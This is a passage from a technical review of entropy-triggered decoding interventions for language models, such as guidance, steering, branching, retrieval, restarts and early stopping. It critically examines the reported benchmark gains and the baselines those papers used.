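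$$\log \hat{P}(x) = \omega \log P(x \mid c) + (1-\omega)\log P(x \mid \bar{c}) + \text{constant}$$

With $\omega$ above 1, tokens that are likelier under the negative prompt than under the real one lose probability. At $\omega = 1.5$, candidate B overtakes the leading candidate A only if

$$\frac{P(A \mid \bar{c})}{P(B \mid \bar{c})} > \left(\frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(B \mid c)}\right)^3$$

If token A has a probability of 0.45 and token B has 0.40, guidance makes B the top choice once A is more than 1.42 times as likely as B under the negative prompt. If A has 0.99 and B has 0.005, A must be nearly 8 million times as likely. Guidance therefore seldom changes the top choice when the model is confident. In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied guidance at every token while Qwen3-8B wrote code, and found that the top choice changed mostly where entropy was high.

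Minimal Test-Time Intervention (MTI) applies guidance only where token entropy exceeds a threshold. It also reduces the memory needed for the negative prediction. A language model normally stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at each step. Ordinary guidance needs a second store for the prompt that produces the negative prediction. MTI instead reuses the first store. It appends "OUTPUT ERROR" to the existing text, takes the resulting distribution as the negative prediction, and returns to the original text to write the next token.

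The table gives average accuracy over seven scores from six benchmarks in general knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, along with the share of tokens that received guidance. All these runs used greedy decoding.

| Where guidance applies | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Share | Qwen3-8B | Share | Qwen3-32B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61.70 | 0% | 79.41 | 0% | 88.67 | 0% |
| Every token | 65.19 | 100% | 79.37 | 100% | 86.02 | 100% |
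| Entropy above 0.1 | 70.20 | 31.4% | 81.85 | 50.5% | 89.18 | 49.1% |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 70.98 | 21.8% | 82.79 | 30.5% | 89.55 | 31.2% |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 69.85 | 12.7% | 81.89 | 9.8% | 89.67 | 13.1% |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 67.51 | 9.3% | 80.83 | 3.3% | 88.32 | 3.4% |
| Entropy above 2.0 | 66.55 | 3.6% | 79.61 | 0.4% | 88.25 | 0.7% |

For DeepSeek-R1-7B, any threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 gave a gain of at least eight points. The best gain for Qwen3-32B was one point. Selective guidance beat guidance at every token for all three models, but the two methods also used different negative prompts. With guidance at every token, the negative prompt replaces the question, while MTI keeps the question and adds two words at the end. Some of the difference could therefore come from a better negative prediction.

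Greedy decoding also inflates the gain for DeepSeek-R1-7B. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model fell into repetition without guidance and scored 29.29%. With guidance at a threshold of 0.5, it scored 51.52%, and this benchmark accounts for about a third of the average gain. But ordinary sampling can also break such loops. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 50.0% on GPQA for what appears to be the same model, with no intervention and a temperature of 0.6.

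If part of the benefit comes from breaking loops, the content of the negative prompt shouldn't matter much. Yang and colleagues tried several prompts with DeepSeek-R1-7B and found that "OUTPUT ERROR" worked better than "OUTPUT CORRECT" or "apple". But even "apple" gave higher accuracy than no intervention, a result they don't explain.

MTI was also tested with sampling on AIME 2024, with the 30 problems run eight times for each setting. DeepSeek-R1-7B rose from 54.17% to 62.92% at a threshold of 1.0, but fell to 51.67% at 0.5, the best setting in the greedy runs. Ling-mini-2.0, another open model, rose from 60.00% to 71.25% at a threshold of 1.0, with guidance on 1.4% of tokens. At a threshold of 2.0 it scored 65.00%, with guidance on 0.01% of tokens. Guidance on so few tokens is unlikely to have produced a five-point gain, which suggests that chance can move these scores by several points.

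Another run reversed the trigger, applying guidance only at tokens at or below 1.5 nats. Qwen3-8B scored 71.67% on AIME 2024 in this run, compared with 78.34% with guidance only above 1.5 nats and 73.75% without guidance. Both guided runs used MTI's negative prompt, so this is a fairer test of where to intervene than the comparison with guidance at every token. Guidance above 1.5 nats produced 11 more correct attempts out of 240 than no guidance. This suggests a benefit, but the gain is small given that the threshold was chosen from several on the same problems.

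Selective guidance saves time. On five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B took 4,547 seconds without guidance, 12,411 with guidance at every token and 4,551 with MTI at a threshold of 1.0. Yang and colleagues attribute MTI's small overhead partly to shorter answers.

### Guidance towards different answers

MTI computes the logits $z + (\omega - 1)(z - \bar{z})$, where $z$ comes from the real prompt and $\bar{z}$ from the negative one. *G2* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula, but to get several different answers to the same question, since chat models often repeat themselves even when a user asks for variety.

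When the model writes a new answer, G2 consults it under three prompts. The ordinary prompt contains only the question. The other two also contain a selection of the earlier answers, and one tells the model to write something different while the other tells it to write something similar. With logits $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ respectively, the new distribution is

$$\text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

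The strength $\alpha$ is zero if the token entropy is below 0.1 nats, and otherwise has a fixed value such as 0.3. A distribution that gives two tokens probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has an entropy of about 0.1 nats, so the trigger exempts only tokens the model is nearly certain about.

MTI treats high entropy as a sign that the model may go wrong, whereas G2 treats it as a sign that the model could say something else. For G2, a high-entropy choice between synonyms is a harmless place to intervene. Its trigger only has to protect tokens that shouldn't change, such as the rest of a half-written word, and low entropy is a plausible sign of such tokens.

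Ruan and colleagues tested G2 by generating ten answers to each question in NoveltyBench, whose questions have many valid answers. One program counts how many of the ten are meaningfully different, and a separate model scores their quality. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 4.02 distinct answers with ordinary sampling and 5.80 with G2, while quality fell from 7.97 to 7.79. Raising the temperature to 1.3 produced 4.63 distinct answers and a quality of 7.69. Showing the model its previous answers and asking for a new one produced 6.58 distinct answers, but quality dropped to 4.73.

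They also applied the same guidance at every token. This produced similar diversity but lower quality than the selective version, which intervened at about 45% fewer tokens. Neither diversity nor quality is computed from the next-token distribution, and the two versions differ only in their trigger. The comparison supports leaving near-certain tokens alone, but it doesn't show that the most uncertain tokens are the best places to intervene. Making the guidance stronger as entropy rose increased diversity but lowered quality considerably.

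G2's extra predictions made it take up to 2.67 times as long as ordinary sampling when it ran the three prompts one after another, and up to 1.31 times as long when it ran them in parallel.

### A correction computed on the spot

MTI and G2 rely on prompts that people wrote in advance. Self-Reflective Generation (SRGen), the method from Mu and colleagues, instead computes a new correction each time its trigger fires. Its threshold adapts to the recent text. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy over the previous 25 tokens, SRGen intervenes when

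$$H_t > \mu + 4\sigma$$

This rule responds more to sudden uncertainty than to sustained uncertainty. Suppose the last 25 tokens had entropies near zero, except for one spike. A second spike triggers the rule only if it reaches about 82% of the height of the first. After two equal spikes, a third spike of the same height doesn't trigger the rule until the first has left the window. SRGen therefore tends to intervene early in a passage where entropy spikes repeatedly, and then stop.

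When the trigger fires, the program pauses and looks for a vector $\delta$ to add to the last hidden state $h$. The final matrix $W$ turns this state into logits, so the new logits are $W(h + \delta)$. The vector starts at zero, and the program adjusts it in three small steps to reduce

$$L(\delta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{text}}(\delta) + \lambda\,H(\delta)$$

The first term is the total surprisal the existing text would have if the program had added the same $\delta$ at every earlier position. It penalises a correction that would make that text less likely. The second term is the entropy of the next token after the correction. Mu and colleagues recommend giving this term a small weight, because minimising entropy alone can push the model towards common but empty words. They use $\lambda = 0.05$ in several tests. The program uses $\delta$ to choose one token and then discards $\delta$. Because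 the loss includes entropy, a fall in entropy would not be evidence that the correction helped.

Accuracy did improve, especially in competition mathematics. The table shows averages over five runs with sampling at temperature 0.6, before and after adding SRGen.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | EvalPlus (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.6 → 22.0 | 6.0 → 9.3 | 34.0 → 41.2 | 31.8 → 33.8 | 45.7 → 47.6 |
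| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.3 → 61.3 | 35.3 → 42.7 | 51.0 → 51.2 | 50.0 → 51.3 | 73.1 → 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.0 → 53.3 | 30.7 → 36.0 | 50.0 → 50.6 | 46.4 → 48.5 | 71.3 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 → 82.7 | 70.7 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 56.8 | 63.5 → 65.7 | 87.1 → 87.8 |

The largest gain, 12 points, corresponds to 18 more correct attempts out of 150. Gains in science and coding were about two points or less, but every model improved on every benchmark, which would be unlikely if the method had no effect. When Mu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B more attempts per problem, its chance of succeeding at least once converged to the unmodified model's. SRGen thus seems to help the model solve problems more reliably, but not to solve many new ones. On 100 mathematics problems, SRGen increased running time by 17%, from 1,025 to 1,198 seconds.

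The reason the correction works is less clear. In tests on 100 problems with greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64% without SRGen and between 70% and 72% with it, regardless of the step size or whether the program took one step or nine. Removing either the entropy term or the other term still left a substantial gain, although using both worked best. Lowering entropy is therefore not necessary for the gain. These different corrections may all help because any moderate change at an uncertain token can divert greedy decoding from a bad path. Using a random vector of the same size would test this, but Mu and colleagues don't report doing so.

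The SRGen paper reports that, across two DeepSeek-R1 models and two benchmarks, the tokens that most often triggered SRGen were function words and connectives, including "the", "so", "but", "that", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "if". The paper interprets these as points where the model commits to a direction. That is plausible for "but" and "perhaps", and it agrees with the word list from Wang and colleagues. But raw counts favour common words, so "the" could top the list even if the model is rarely uncertain about it. Dividing each count by the word's total number of occurrences would show which words trigger SRGen unusually often.

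In one example, changing a single token changed the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was asked to find N if the first N positive odd numbers sum to 121. When restating the problem, it wrote "even" instead of "odd" after "the first N positive", which led to the answer 10. With SRGen, it wrote "odd" and reached the correct answer, 11.

### Steering vectors and the one-token lag

SRGen computes a new vector at each intervention, but most work on editing hidden states uses a steering vector that researchers prepare in advance. A common recipe, according to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to average the hidden states over two contrasting groups of examples, such as answers that do and don't show some behaviour. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $v$. During generation, the program adds this direction at a chosen layer $\ell$:

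$$\tilde{h}_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell} + m_t\,\alpha\,v$$

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to compare rules that steer the same share of tokens. Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $m_t$ is 1 when the trigger fires and 0 otherwise. The remaining layers process the edited state and produce the next-token distribution. Adding a vector $\delta$ after the last layer, as SRGen does, shifts the logits by $W\delta$ regardless of the text. But the effect of an edit in the middle of the network depends on how the later layers process it, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts.

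Steering at every token also moves hidden states away from those that occurred in training, and strong steering can make the text less fluent. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) rescales the hidden state to its original length after each edit and weakens the steering as the answer proceeds. Neither remedy needs an uncertainty signal. A trigger would instead limit steering to particular tokens, but an entropy-based trigger has a timing problem.

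Suppose a model has written "They signed the treaty in". The network processes "in" layer by layer, including layer $\ell$, and ends with equal probabilities for "Vienna" and "Paris". The program can compute the entropy, 0.69 nats, only after the final layer has run, when it is too late to edit layer $\ell$.

Waiting one token before steering takes little extra computation. The program lets the model choose a city and applies the steering vector while the network processes that city's name. The edit can then affect what follows the name, perhaps a full stop, but not the uncertain choice of city. Eshraghi and colleagues accept this one-token lag for the entropy rule in their comparison, as must any entropy rule that runs the network only once per token. Readers can't detect the lag if a paper reports only the share of steered tokens, because the share is the same with or without it.

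Starting to steer one token late probably makes little difference if the aim is a friendlier tone over several paragraphs, but it is too late if the aim is to influence a single choice made at that token. Steering can still affect later text, because the model stores keys and values from the edited state and attends to them at each following token.

The alternative is to recompute the current position, as HEST does in *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). When entropy is high, HEST deletes the stored keys and values for that position, runs the network again with an edited hidden state, and picks the token from the new distribution. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model is usually confident again one position later, so a delayed edit would mostly affect tokens that didn't need it. Recomputing takes one extra run of the network for each flagged token, which adds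 little computation when the trigger fires at a few percent of tokens but nearly doubles it if the trigger fires at most of them.

A program can avoid both the lag and the extra run by using a signal that is available before the edit. *GAPS* (2026) describes triggers that depend on the current hidden state instead of the output distribution. Eshraghi and colleagues' own rules work this way. They measure how closely the state at layer $\ell$ already matches the desired behaviour and steer mainly where the match is poor. These rules do not measure uncertainty about the next token, and they act one token sooner than the entropy rule in the same comparison. If they perform better, part of the advantage may come from timing.

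## Interventions that branch, look things up, call another model or stop

A program that edits the next token has to commit to the edit without comparing how the text would continue otherwise. When uncertainty is high, it can instead generate several continuations, search a document collection, use a larger model to generate the next token, or restart the answer. It can also stop when uncertainty is low.

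Most of these interventions add computation, and extra computation tends to raise scores wherever a program spends it. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, is then

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Someone who guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions ($q = 0.25$) would reach a pass@8 of 90%. Pass@k is useful in training, where software can check every attempt, but a user who receives eight different answers still has to choose one. The mean accuracy of the attempts, or the accuracy of the most common answer, is closer to what the user would get.

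### Branching at uncertain tokens

*EAGer* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2025) generates up to 32 solutions to a problem by starting with one and splitting it only where the model is uncertain, whereas a program would normally write each solution from the beginning. At each token, the program computes the entropy over the 20 most probable candidates, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If the entropy reaches a threshold and there are fewer than 32 texts, the program copies the text so far and continues one copy with the most probable token and the other with the second most probable. Otherwise it samples one token as usual. Each copy can split again later, and the program writes all of them to the end without scoring or pruning any. If 1,000 tokens pass without a split, it stops checking whether to split.

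Branching only when uncertainty reaches a threshold saves tokens because the copies share everything before the split. On easy problems, uncertainty may never reach the threshold, so the program writes only one solution.

Scalena and colleagues used ten mathematics problems to choose a threshold for each model, all between 2.0 and 2.5. If the entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, an even split between seven tokens has an entropy of 1.95 nats, which is too low to cause a branch. EAGer therefore does not branch when the model is evenly split between two methods of proof. When the model has enough candidates to cause a branch, EAGer explores only two of them.

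The basic version is called EAGer-init. EAGer-adapt gives some of the saved computation to problems that reached the limit of 32 texts. Full EAGer gives it to problems that still have no correct solution, so it suits training on problems with known answers but can't be used in deployment.

The table compares 32 independent samples with the two versions that don't need the correct answers, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. It also includes ESC, which samples in small groups and stops when the answers agree, and DeepConf, which abandons a solution when the model's confidence drops. Each cell gives pass@k, mean accuracy and the number of tokens as a share of what the 32 samples used.

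| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 samples | 80% / 62% / 100% | 80% / 65% / 100% | 90% / 67% / 100% |
| ESC | 80% / 63% / 65% | 80% / 66% / 59% | 90% / 69% / 70% |
| DeepConf | 80% / 68% / 88% | 80% / 70% / 86% | 93% / 68% / 70% |
| EAGer-init | 77% / 60% / 47% | 73% / 59% / 36% | 90% / 66% / 50% |
| EAGer-adapt | 80% / 68% / 71% | 77% / 68% / 59% | 95% / 68% / 50% |

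EAGer-init cut the tokens by at least half but lost a little accuracy, and EAGer-adapt recovered most of the loss. The savings are approximate, since EAGer-adapt's share for Qwen3-4B is 53% in another table in the paper, instead of 71%. Scalena and colleagues also varied the limit on the number of texts from 1 to 32 and plotted pass@k against tokens. EAGer did better than independent sampling for the same number of tokens, so its advantage doesn't depend on comparing it with a wasteful baseline.

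At thresholds of 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5, EAGer-init almost never branched on Qwen3-4B. It wrote about one solution per problem and solved 60%, 70% and 60% of the 30 problems. With so little branching, the threshold can hardly explain the ten-point difference. Chance can produce a difference that large on so few problems, so differences of a few points in the table mean little. These single solutions used about 2% as many tokens as 32 samples. The most common answer among the 32 samples was correct for 70% of the problems, so by this measure a user would have gained little from the other 31 samples.

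The paper's abstract reports a 37% relative improvement in pass@k on AIME 2025. Full EAGer, which had access to the correct answers, achieved this by raising SmolLM3-3B's score from 53% to 73%. The model's ordinary samples often repeated one phrase until they reached the length limit, and only 6% of them were correct.

Entropy may help mainly by identifying difficult problems. Scalena and colleagues found a correlation of −0.55 between the height of the entropy peaks and the share of correct solutions, using 32 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B. jonahsamost found that entropy distinguishes hard problems from easy ones better than it distinguishes right from wrong attempts at the same problem. EAGer could therefore save tokens by writing fewer solutions to easy problems, even if the position of each branch made no difference. Branching at random tokens, while writing as many solutions to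 each problem as EAGer does, would test whether the position matters, but Scalena and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Letting a reward model choose among branches

EAGer produces a set of solutions but does not choose between them. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) chooses during generation, using a process reward model, a separate model that scores the reasoning in unfinished solutions.

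Their program keeps four partial solutions and extends each by one step, usually a sentence or paragraph. If the entropy of any token in the step exceeds a threshold, the program returns to the first such token and writes four continuations from there. A partial solution whose entropy stays below the threshold gets one continuation. The program then removes exact duplicates, scores the remaining candidates with the reward model, and keeps the four with the highest scores.

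If $u$ of the four partial solutions are uncertain, the program has $4 + 3u$ candidates to score. Beam search, the usual version of this procedure, writes four continuations of every partial solution, so it always has 16 to score. When branching on entropy with one uncertain solution, there are seven candidates.

The outcome measure is the share of correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each answer with the known solution. The table gives results for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The voting column shows the accuracy of the most common answer among 16 samples.

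| Model | One answer | Voting | Beam search | Entropy-gated branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4% | 74.2% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.8% | 78.6% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.8% | 42.8% | 45.8% | 44.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 56.4% | 55.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% | 57.8% | 60.2% | 62.2% |

Beam search is the most informative baseline because it uses the same reward model and generates at least as many candidates. Across six models and five benchmarks, entropy-gated branching beat it in 20 of 30 comparisons and tied in two, while running 31% to 75% faster. The methods in the first two columns did not use the reward model, which has 7 billion parameters and is larger than most of the models it guides. The voting results also look weak, since voting over 16 samples normally improves accuracy but scored about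 four points below a single answer for the two larger Qwen models.

Li and colleagues describe beam search as entropy-gated branching with a threshold of zero, which would make the trigger the only difference between the two methods. Their results make this doubtful. Qwen3-8B scored 82.4% on MATH-500 with beam search, 69.0% with a threshold of 0.5 bits and about 85% with thresholds from 2 to 3 bits. Most steps probably contain a token above 0.5 bits, so the model would branch nearly as often with that threshold as with beam search, yet it scored 13 points lower. Some of the difference may arise because beam search branches at the start of a step, while entropy-gated branching does so at an uncertain token within it. For Llama-3.2-1B, every threshold tested between the extremes did worse on MATH-500 than both always branching and never branching.

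Fewer branches could also help for a reason unrelated to entropy. The reward model makes mistakes, and a bad candidate is more likely to receive a high score when there are more candidates. Branching just as often at random steps would give the same protection.

Extra computation can also go into a model's built-in reasoning mode, which Li and colleagues turned off for Qwen3 in their main tests. On mock questions for Level II of the CFA, an exam for financial analysts, Qwen3-8B scored 61.4% with entropy-gated branching alone and 68.8% with reasoning mode alone. Using both raised the score to 73.0% but took about 280 seconds per question, compared with 60 for branching alone.

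### Restarting from uncertain tokens

*Think Twice Before You Write* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for uncertain tokens only after the model has finished a solution. The program cuts the solution just before each of the highest-entropy tokens and pools the resulting partial solutions. It then takes one, adds the most probable next token and lets the model finish the solution in the usual way, repeating this until it accepts a result.

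Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 84.2% to 99.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 45.0% to 97.5% on 40 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. But it isn't clear how the program decided to stop. The paper describes a rule that accepts a solution if the entropy at the end of the reasoning is low and stable, but it also mentions checking whether the finished solution is correct, and it records how many attempts each problem needed "before success".

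The results are hard to explain without such a check. The model's first answer was wrong for 22 of the 40 AMC problems, and a final score of 97.5% means only one was still wrong at the end. A program that used only entropy would have had to reject at least 21 of the 22 wrong answers while averaging 1.6 attempts per problem. The confidence signals that Yona and colleagues reviewed are far less accurate than this. If the search did stop at the first correct answer, the 97.5% is a form of pass@k with as many as 21 attempts, and we can learn little about the method by comparing it with the 45.0% for one attempt.

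The same doubt affects the cost comparison with GPT-5. On altered GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B with the search scored 99.2% at 0.05 cents per problem, while GPT-5, with one attempt at each problem, scored 96.6% at 0.52 cents.

A comparison with random restarts is fairer, because any advantage from checking the answers would apply to both methods. He and colleagues gave both methods the same limits and tested them on altered versions of the two benchmarks.

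| Model and altered benchmark | First attempt | Restart at random tokens | Restart at high-entropy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.3% | 85.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 42.7% | 92.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 79.5% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o, AMC | 43.2% | 87.6% | 91.9% |

Restarting at high-entropy tokens worked better than restarting at random ones in all four cases. On the AMC problems, random restarts produced about 90% of the gain for both models, so most of that gain came from trying again. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, random restarts produced less than half of the gain and took 95 seconds per question, compared with 38 for high-entropy restarts.

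### Looking things up

A retrieved document can supply a fact that the model never learned, which another attempt by the same model can't do. Two earlier methods search for documents when the model is uncertain. FLARE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), has the model draft its next sentence and keeps the draft if every token has a high enough probability. Otherwise, the program uses the draft as a search query, after removing the low-probability tokens or turning them into questions, and the model writes the sentence again with the retrieved documents in its prompt.

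FLARE reacts to any improbable token, even if nothing depends on it. DRAGIN (Su and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct this by giving token $i$ the score

$$S_i = H_i \cdot a_i \cdot c_i$$

Here $H_i$ is the token entropy, and $a_i$ is the greatest attention to token $i$ from any later token. Attention is the weight the network gives to an earlier token when it processes a new one. The factor $c_i$ is 0 for common function words and 1 for everything else, so an uncertain choice between "since" and "because" scores zero. An uncertain name scores highly if a later token gives it a lot of attention. When the score passes a threshold, the program cuts the text at that token, builds a query from the earlier words that received the most attention there, and lets the model continue with the results. Because $a_i$ depends on later tokens, the model has to generate text past an uncertain token before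 the program can intervene.

Both papers measured the correctness of answers to sets of questions and compared their triggers with retrieval at fixed intervals. Retrieving at every sentence is a demanding baseline because, although it takes the most computation, it also covers the confident errors that an uncertainty trigger misses. But irrelevant documents can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a selective trigger could in principle improve accuracy as well as save computation. Whether it does depends on the search engine as much as on the model, because high entropy about a treaty doesn't show whether the search engine's documents mention it.

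### Borrowing tokens from a stronger model

A larger model can also supply the uncertain token directly. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model not trained to reason, and Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. The small model writes the text until the trigger fires, then the larger model picks one token and the small model continues.

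Their main signal is disagreement between the two models. If $p_b$ is the small model's next-token distribution and $p_r$ the larger one's, the signal is the cross-entropy

$$s_t = -\sum_{v} p_b(v)\,\ln p_r(v)$$

This is the average surprisal that the larger model would assign to the small model's choices. The trigger fires if $s_t$ is both above a threshold set on separate problems and several times higher than its average over the previous 64 tokens.

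Cross-entropy is the small model's own entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models' distributions are identical. If both models give "since" and "because" a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69 nats even though the models agree completely. Shen and colleagues found that the tokens with the most disagreement were largely those with the highest entropy. Some of this overlap follows from the definition of cross-entropy, but they took it as confirmation that the models diverge where the small one is uncertain.

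They also tried the KL divergence alone and the small model's entropy alone. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| Which tokens the larger model picks | Share of tokens | Mean accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Random tokens | 10% | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Random tokens | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| The beginning of the answer | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
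| High cross-entropy | 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| High cross-entropy | 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| High KL divergence | 8% | 55.4% | 74.6% |
| High entropy of the small model | 8% | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| High entropy of the small model | 20% | 71.3% | 86.4% |
| All (Qwen3-8B alone) | 100% | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Replacing 10% of tokens at random improved mean accuracy by 5 points, while replacing 8% at high-entropy positions improved it by 53 points. This is strong evidence that the choice of tokens matters here. At most random positions, the larger model would probably have written the same token anyway. Disagreement was most common early in the text, but handing over the whole opening helped much less than replacing selected tokens, which rules out the simpler explanation that the gain comes just from replacing early tokens.

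Shen and colleagues present the entropy trigger as a substitute for disagreement that needs less compute, yet it gave the best results in the table, and they don't explain why. This is surprising because disagreement was better at predicting wrong answers. When they averaged each signal over the 100 highest-scoring tokens in a solution, disagreement predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.773 on MATH-500 and 0.851 on GSM8K, compared with 0.718 and 0.817 for entropy.

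The paper reports that guidance at 13% of tokens, using cross-entropy, fixed 152 of 400 problems and broke only three. A problem counts as broken only if at least one of its eight attempts was right before guidance and all eight are wrong with it, so a fall from eight correct attempts to one wouldn't appear in either count. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the writer and guidance at about 6% of tokens, pass@8 on GSM8K rose from 93% to 97%, but mean accuracy fell from 75.4% to 72.0%, so guidance must have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

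Pass@8 is even less informative on GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have four options, because eight random guesses would include the correct answer about 90% of the time. On 50 of these questions, pass@8 rose from 78% to 88% with guidance at 5% of tokens, while the larger model alone scored 78%. Mean accuracy rose from 22.5%, slightly below chance, to 37.1%, compared with 63.2% for the larger model alone.

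None of these comparisons holds computation equal. The disagreement trigger runs both models at every token, so letting the larger model write everything would take less computation and give better answers. For this reason, Shen and colleagues describe the trigger as a diagnostic tool. The entropy trigger calls the larger model less often, but that model must still process all the text the small one has written before it can predict the next token. Processing a finished stretch in one pass is faster than writing it token by token, but supplying 8% of the tokens still takes much more than 8% of the computation the larger model would need to write the whole answer.

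### Revising, resetting and stopping

Correa and de Matos built a loop that waits until a draft is complete and sends the most uncertain drafts, about 31% of them, back to the model for revision with a list of the uncertain tokens. Comparing the revised answers with single drafts would attribute any gain from the extra pass to the loop's use of uncertainty. A baseline with the same computation would revise an equal share of drafts chosen at random. Including the same kind of list in those revisions would isolate the effect of choosing drafts by uncertainty. Running the loop without the list would then show whether the list helps.

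*ERGO* (2025) presents a method for conversations in which the user reveals a task over several messages. When entropy passes a threshold, the program puts a rewritten prompt into a new chat without the previous turns, and the model answers that prompt. This removes the earlier text, including any mistakes, which a revision would keep in the prompt.

The evaluation compares ERGO with the same conversation without resets and, as an upper bound, with a single message that contains the whole task. These comparisons can show that resets help, but not that the trigger chooses the right turns for them, because a fresh prompt containing everything the user has said would probably help at most points in a long conversation. Testing the trigger would require resetting equally often at other turns. The signal is also imprecise for some of the models because OpenAI's interface returned only the top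 20 log-probabilities. *ERGO* warns that this matters most for tasks with short responses.

A program can also intervene when uncertainty is low rather than high. If a reasoning model already seems sure of its answer, the program ends the reasoning and saves the remaining tokens. *Think Just Enough* (2025) uses entropy over a sequence as the signal and reports savings of 25% to 50% with no loss of accuracy. It also reports that the signal was missing in ordinary instruction-tuned models, so a stopping rule developed on a reasoning model would be unsafe to use on them.

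The natural baseline for an entropy-based stopping rule is a fixed limit that gives the same average length. Some models reason for longer than they need to, so a shorter limit could save tokens without any measure of uncertainty. In Qi's experiment with function calls, a short limit also gave much better answers than a long one. An entropy rule has to do better than the best fixed limit by stopping at different points on different problems. However, it will stop a model that is confidently wrong before the model has a chance to correct the mistake. Average accuracy can hide these errors if the rule also keeps some models from abandoning right answers, so it would be more informative to count how many answers the rule fixes and how many it breaks.

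## Choosing the threshold

The same intervention can help at one threshold and hurt at another. With a low threshold, the program intervenes at more of the model's errors, but also at more tokens where nothing was wrong.

### Ways to set it

The simplest rule fires the trigger when $H_t > \theta$, where $\theta$ is a fixed value. MTI uses this rule, and its best threshold differed between models. A program can apply this rule as soon as it has the next-token distribution. But an entropy of 1 nat may be rare for one model and common for another, and changing the temperature or the number of returned log-probabilities also changes how often the trigger fires.

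A quantile rule adapts to the model by flagging a set share of the observed entropies. For $n$ tokens, the threshold is

$$\theta_q = \min\left\{h : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[H_i \le h] \ge q\right\}$$

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses $q = 0.9$ when training reasoning models to write shorter solutions, which flags the most uncertain tenth of the tokens in each text. Training makes a model more confident, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer tokens, while a quantile continues to flag a tenth. However, it flags the same share of an easy text as of a hard one. Computing the quantile also requires the finished text, so this version works only in training. A deployed program could compute the quantile from earlier texts, but the threshold would then stay fixed until someone recomputed it.

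Jiang and colleagues also found that where a high-entropy token occurs can matter. They split DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's solutions to MATH-500 problems at high-entropy tokens. Removing the last segment cut the number of reasoning tokens by 26.8% and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. They therefore penalise a flagged token only if the solution is correct and the token comes later than the length of the shortest correct solution to the same problem.

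A running rule like SRGen's compares each token's entropy with the mean and standard deviation of the recent ones:

$$H_t > \mu_t + k\sigma_t$$

SRGen uses $k = 4$, but $k$ alone doesn't determine the intervention rate. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ were the mean and standard deviation of entropy over all the tokens, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality would limit the rate to $1/(1+k^2)$, or 5.9% for $k = 4$. The rate would be 0.003% if the entropies followed a normal distribution and 0.7% if they followed an exponential one, so the same $k$ can give rates that differ by a factor of about 200.

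Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, use a stricter version in training. At the ends of sentences, their program can raise the probability of a word such as "wait" or "because" to 0.5. It does so only if the entropy exceeds

$$\theta = \max(W) + c\left(\text{std}(W) + \frac{g}{G}\,\bar{s}\right)$$

Here $W$ contains the last three entropies at sentence ends, $c$ is a constant, $g/G$ is the fraction of training completed, and $\bar{s}$ is the average standard deviation across the batch. The entropy must therefore exceed each of the previous three. If all orderings of the four values were equally likely, this would happen a quarter of the time, and the added term makes it rarer.

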